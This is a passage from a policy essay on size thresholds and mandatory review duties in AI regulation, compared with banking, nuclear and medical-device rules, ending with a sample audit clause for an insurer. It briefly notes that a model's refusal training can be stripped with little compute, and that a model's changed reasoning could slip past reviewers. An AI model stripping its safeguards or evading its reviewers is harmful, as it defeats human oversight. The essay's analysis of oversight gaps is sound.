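Size is also a poor guide to danger when a small system can do great harm. The European Commission says the DSA threshold is based exclusively on reach, which makes sense for harms that spread through an audience, such as election disinformation. It makes less sense for an AI model that could help somebody build a weapon, since one user may be enough to cause the harm. The draft avoids this problem by tying its limits to the harm from each decision, so a small insurer has to spend as long on a cancer claim as a large insurer does. A law on catastrophic risks could similarly base its strictest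 duties on what a model can do, and use revenue only to decide which companies must do paperwork that small ones would struggle to afford.

### The $50 billion bank

Legislators can raise a tier's threshold until it no longer covers the organisations it was meant for. Before SB 53 became law, legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

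American banking law shows how a size threshold can change after it is set. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, directed the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised that figure to $250 billion, though it let the Fed apply standards to banks with $100 billion or more. In 2019 the Fed adopted a "tailoring" rule that sorted large banks into four categories and eased the requirements for many of them.

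Silicon Valley Bank grew past $100 billion in assets in 2021 and failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers for failing to control its risks. It found that supervisors didn't appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and were too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. The report also blamed the tailoring approach and a shift towards less assertive supervision.

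The Federal Reserve's review also found that under the old rules, SVB would have had its first supervisory stress test, which estimates how a bank would fare in a crisis, in 2020. Under the new rules, its first was due in 2024, a year after it failed. The old rules would also have subjected SVB to the full liquidity coverage ratio because of its foreign business. That ratio requires enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. In December 2022, SVB had only about 91% of the required assets, a gap of about $8 billion that grew to about $14 billion by February. A lighter version for banks of its type would have started to apply later in 2023, and SVB would have passed it in both months.

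This doesn't prove that the higher threshold caused the failure. RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Fed's report as saying that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank, though they would probably have made it more resilient. If the old rules had stayed in place, SVB might also have limited its size or foreign business to avoid them. Supervisors already had plenty to act on, since the bank had 31 unresolved warnings when it failed, three times the average for its peers.

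Others put more of the blame on supervisors. Davis Polk notes that the Fed's inspector general blamed tailoring for weaker supervision only in the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, a new outside review, whose initial findings came out in September 2026, attributed the collapse partly to a "culture of risk aversion" among the Fed's supervisory staff and not to deregulation. Campbell (2026) reports in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the review has so far mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews. In a June letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), senators questioned the review's independence. They objected that the firm running it appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, the architect of the 2019 changes, and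 that Michelle Bowman, the Fed official who hired the firm, had voted for those changes.

Even if the new review is right about the supervisors, the lost requirements and the $8 billion gap remain. Investigators could calculate that gap because both versions of the rule were in writing.

Written tiers therefore make a retreat visible but don't prevent it. The DSA's population formula gives some protection because the Commission can't raise the threshold whenever companies complain, though EU legislators could still amend the formula. California's arrangement is looser. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered, but the final Act leaves that decision to the legislature, with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

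## Mandatory review when systems grow

A review duty is an obligation to decide again, at a set time or after a set change, whether practice still meets a standard. California's yearly recommendations are a mild form of this. Standards are silently reinterpreted partly because nobody has to reconsider what a vague word requires, and review duties are meant to change that.

The timing of reviews matters a lot when growth is fast. Suppose the insurance company grows steadily from 1,000 decisions a day to 10,000 within a year and keeps its ten reviewers. If it held a review every January, the reviewers would have 288 seconds for each file at the first review and 29 seconds at the next. If it had to hold a review whenever volume doubled, it would do so at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 decisions, when the reviewers still had 144, 72 and 36 seconds. But if the company stopped growing, the doubling rule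 would never apply again, while a yearly review would still give somebody a chance to notice if the reviewers slowly became careless.

### Yearly reviews in California and the EU

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider each year whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology. These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The department doesn't have to consider whether companies have started interpreting their own safety frameworks more loosely, and the legislature can ignore its advice.

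The EU's AI Act requires more of the European Commission, which must assess each year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumed in its main projection, they will grow about 450-fold between one report and the next.

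The Act therefore also lets the Commission change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations between reports, for example because algorithms have become more efficient. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a change, but the change doesn't require a new law. Any change would be public, but the Commission has to act only "when necessary" and doesn't have to publish a decision to keep the threshold as it is. The threshold could become outdated without any record that anyone had reviewed it and thought it was still right.

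### Ninety days for the Pentagon

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a much tighter schedule. Issued in June, it gave the Defense Department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". Three months after the September deadline, the department had published no new version, so there is no public evidence that it finished on time.

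The memorandum sets no consequence for missing a deadline and states that nobody can enforce it in court. If the department does nothing, the 2023 text stays in force. It's also unclear whether the yearly reviews run from the date of the memorandum or from the update. If they run from the update, a late update would postpone them too.

Another part of the memorandum handles delay better. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets agency heads grant exceptions. Each exception expires within a year unless it is renewed, and the agency head must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

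CSIS calls the yearly review the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although general Pentagon rules already called for reviewing directives about every ten years. CSIS argues that the update will matter only if the new definition of an autonomous weapon system covers targeting software. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Horowitz writes that an update was already expected and makes sense given the pace of change, but that its value depends on its contents.

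The review could well loosen the standard. The memorandum requires the new directive to fit a policy of faster adoption, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The policy also calls for reliable and controllable systems, so the department could also use the review to add safeguards. Gallego, who had objected to the short deadline, warned that an update that weakened safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

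The department would both interpret and review its own policy, though Congress could change that. Liang reports that the House defense bill would order an update of the directive. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law once the department issues them. The department would then need Congress's approval to relax those rules at the next yearly review.

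### Risk reports twice a year

Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months. The first came out in February 2026 and the second on August 14, roughly at the six-month limit. Each report must discuss noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards differed from what the last report described. This requirement helps detect silent reinterpretation because it covers practice as well as text. The August report also has a section on policy changes since February, including two revised capability thresholds.

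Anthropic's second risk report corrected its first. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the second report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and took a less favourable view of its earlier position on chemical and biological weapons. Reviews in which a company admits such mistakes are worth having, but a report every six months is a slow way to find a fault that continuous measurement might have caught within days.

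Anthropic chooses its outside reviewers, but a separate trust must approve them, and they can't have a financial interest in the company. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand reviews that the policy doesn't require. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, which had reviewed the company's earlier reports, would get "employee-like access".

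Giving reviewers access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what they found, as the redactions in the November assessment showed. But METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made the redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

Anthropic also plans to commission an outside check roughly once a year on whether it followed its own procedures. The check doesn't cover the substance of its decisions, so it would catch a late report but not an officer who had begun to accept weaker arguments as "strong".

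The policy has a rule on extra analysis for "significantly more capable" public models and a similar rule for internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Events in November showed how differently people can read such thresholds. Early that month, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the policy with METR's public findings and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Four days after her article, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold.

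### "Substantial modification" in the EU

Some laws require a new review when the system itself changes. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change made after release that the provider had not originally planned and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

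Anyone else who substantially modifies the system takes on the provider's duties. Most of the rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

The definition fits a new model better than it fits growth in use. A recruitment company that replaces its ranking model has clearly changed the system and has to ask whether the change is substantial. If the same software goes from 1,000 applicants a day to 10,000, its supervisors have a tenth of the time for each applicant, but the company could reasonably say that there was no modification to assess. Other duties in the Act, including human oversight, would still apply, but this trigger wouldn't require anyone to check whether the oversight still worked.

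For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it decides whether a change is substantial and, if so, whether the changed system passes. The exception for planned changes gives the provider more discretion. When a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described in the original technical documents don't count as substantial. A reviewer could check changes against a description such as "retraining on new applications up to four times a year, with these accuracy limits", but "continuous improvement" would cover almost anything.

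The Commission's July 2025 guidelines contain a related trigger for companies that modify somebody else's general-purpose model. Such a company takes on the duties of a provider if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations.

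That test makes "significant" easier to apply because a company can calculate the answer. But the guidelines measure compute, which often has little to do with how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's training to refuse dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, and it may matter far more than a large, harmless modification.

### "More than a minimal increase" in nuclear risk

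American nuclear regulators have worked on the same problem for decades. Operators constantly replace pumps, rewrite procedures and install new controls, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) couldn't approve every change in advance. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 lets operators make a change without prior NRC approval unless it meets one of eight criteria. Four of these apply when a change causes "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents already analysed in the plant's safety report, the likelihood of equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Another covers changes that could cause a new type of accident.

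The wording was stricter before 1999. An operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", which literally covered any increase. Industry guidance from 1989 told operators they could disregard negligible increases, and NRC staff later challenged that reading. The NRC settled the dispute in 1999 by rewriting the rule to permit minimal increases without approval. As with the safety margin in Anthropic's first policy, some practice had changed before the text did.

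Operators would have had much the same argument over "minimal", but guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, made the term somewhat more specific. The NRC endorsed the guidance in 2000.

| What the change affects | Increase that the guidance generally accepts as minimal |
|---|---|
| Accident frequency, if the operator has calculated it | Up to 10%, or any increase that leaves the frequency below one in a million per year |
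| Likelihood that a component malfunctions, if calculated | Up to a doubling |
| Radiation dose from an accident | Up to a tenth of the gap between the calculated dose and the legal limit, as long as the dose stays within a separate NRC guideline |

Applying these numbers still takes judgment, because an operator often can't calculate a frequency and has to ask whether there is a clear upward trend. But an inspector who disagrees with the operator can point to a published measure.

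The separate guideline in the last row prevents a long series of small changes from using up the margin. Suppose the calculated dose is 5 units and the legal limit is 25. Without approval, the first change may add a tenth of the 20-unit gap, which brings the dose to 7. The second may add 1.8 and the third 1.62, which brings it to 10.42. If the gap were the only test, fourteen such changes could push the dose above 20 without approval. With a fixed guideline of 10, the operator needs approval for the third change. The shuttle engineers had no such fixed guideline when they compared each new sign of O-ring damage with the last.

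Operators interpret the rule themselves, but when they evaluate a change under the criteria and conclude that it doesn't need approval, they must write down why. They must keep that record until the plant's licence ends and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors can then check a sample of the records.

Inspectors can also miss weaknesses in a company's evaluation. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. It asked the NRC to approve some related licence changes but decided that the new design as a whole didn't need approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in many others. The company never restarted either reactor. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had missed an opportunity in a 2009 inspection to identify weaknesses in the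 company's evaluation of whether it needed approval. NRC staff disagreed about whether the change had needed it.

A full licence review might also have missed the design fault, so a stricter reading might not have saved the plant. But even with eight criteria, detailed guidance and a written evaluation, experts could disagree about a large change years later. AI developers have much less experience to draw on, and they have no equivalent of a nuclear plant's safety report, which describes in detail the design and the accidents that the operator must compare each change against.

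### Plans for changing medical AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to have the argument earlier. The maker of an FDA-cleared medical device normally needs a new clearance for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Guidance from 2017 breaks this standard into a series of questions about software changes. For example, a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity usually doesn't need a new clearance, but one that creates a new risk of significant harm does.

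A maker that retrains an AI device every few months would have to go through these questions each time, and might have to wait for the agency's answer. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan has three parts:

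- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control those risks.

A company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The protocol could require the update to find at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. If an update finds 88%, the company can't release it under the plan. The company and the FDA agreed on the 90% minimum before either knew the result, so nobody has to debate whether a shortfall of two percentage points is "significant".

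The EU's exception for planned changes is similar, but the provider often approves its own plan, whereas in the US the regulator sees the plan first. Under the 2022 law, a competitor that seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to an existing device must also compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared, not a version later changed under a plan. This prevents permitted changes from becoming the baseline for another company's device.

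Hart's warning about settling future cases "in the dark" applies to these plans. A maker can plan for a new scanner but not for a use that nobody has thought of, and the usual vague test applies to any change outside the plan. Growth in use can also go unnoticed, because a hospital might double the number of scans each radiologist has to check without altering the software. The maker could include a workload limit in its instructions but would need the hospital's cooperation to enforce it.

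### Where reviews go wrong

Each weakness in these regimes calls for a different repair.

| Failure | Example | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreter reviews itself | An EU provider decides whether its own change is substantial | An independent reviewer with full access, whom the interpreter can't choose or dismiss alone |
| The review loosens the standard | A Pentagon update could put speed ahead of safeguards | A published record of interpretations, which compares each one with the first as well as the latest |
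| The trigger is vague | "Significantly more capable" in Anthropic's policy | A measured trigger and a published way of counting |
| The deadline passes | Directive 3000.09 in September 2026 | A default that takes effect if no review happens |

A published record prevents anyone from later claiming that a standard had always meant the same thing. The standard can still be loosened, and sometimes it should be. A review that could only add requirements would preserve procedures long after everyone knew they were useless. The NRC, for example, had good reason to stop requiring operators to seek approval for trivial increases.

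It is harder to choose what happens by default when a review isn't finished on time. If the old permission continues, anyone who benefits from current practice has a reason to delay. If permission lapses, a slow reviewer can shut down a useful system. Renewal can also become a formality, as it did when the secret court kept renewing its orders for telephone records. The court had to decide again each time the orders expired, but the expiry didn't ensure that anyone argued against renewal.

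### A clause for the insurance company

The company could add this clause to its promise of appropriate human review. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The approved volume is 1,000 decisions a day. After each review that the company passes, it becomes the daily volume at which that review began.
2. A new review begins when the weekly average reaches twice the approved volume, when an update changes the software's answer on more than 2% of a fixed set of 1,000 old files, or twelve months after the last review began.
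3. The insurance regulator chooses an outside auditor, and the company pays. The auditor plants 100 errors among the files and compares the reviewers' results with those of the first review as well as the latest.
4. Within 60 days, the auditor publishes a finding with reasons, the average time per file, the number of errors that reviewers caught, and any practice that the auditor has accepted for the first time.
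5. If the company fails, or if the auditor publishes nothing in time, the company may use the software only up to the approved volume until it passes.

The table follows the company through a year of steady growth, from 1,000 decisions a day to 10,000.

| Month | Decisions a day | Seconds per file with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed to keep 288 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 288 | 10 |
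| 3.6: review begins | 2,000 | 144 | 20 |
| 7.2: review begins, if the company passed | 4,000 | 72 | 40 |
| 10.8: review begins, if the company passed again | 8,000 | 36 | 80 |
| 12 | 10,000 | 29 | 100 |

Suppose the company hires nobody. At the first review, its reviewers caught 80 of the 100 planted errors. When volume reaches 2,000 decisions a day, they catch only 60, and the auditor finds that their review is no longer appropriate. By the end of the 60 days, the company is making about 2,900 decisions a day and has to cut its use of the software back to 1,000 a day. If staff need 20 minutes to decide each of the other 1,900 claims without the software, the company needs about 80 more people. Twenty extra reviewers would have kept the time per file at 288 seconds. Hiring reviewers early is now cheaper, which reverses the review desk manager's earlier incentive.

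The company could fairly complain that a slow auditor would do it the same damage. The regulator might therefore allow one extension of 30 days, as long as it published the reasons. Without a limit on extensions, the default would have little effect.

A company that hires some people, but not enough, is harder to judge. Its reviewers might catch 80 of 100 planted errors in the first test, then 76, 72 and 68 in later ones. A drop of four could easily be chance, so an auditor who compared each result only with the previous one might pass the company every time. The drop from 80 to 68 is less likely to be chance. The auditor could plant more errors to check whether the decline was real, and would have to publicly explain any decision that 68 was still enough.

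The company might instead ask to let very good screening software clear most of the files. The clause doesn't forbid this, but the auditor would have to list it as a newly accepted practice, and the company would have to amend its promise to review every decision.

The company could still try to delay a review by changing how it counts decisions. If a patient submits five bills and the company starts to treat them as one decision, the official volume drops although the work stays the same. To prevent this, the regulator would need to publish a definition of a decision and apply it to the company's subsidiaries too.

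The test on old files also has a gap, because a more capable model might give the same answers as its predecessor while reasoning in ways that the reviewers can't follow. The update then wouldn't trigger a review, and the reviewers might miss new kinds of error until the yearly audit. The audit would find the problem only if the auditor had thought to plant errors of that kind.
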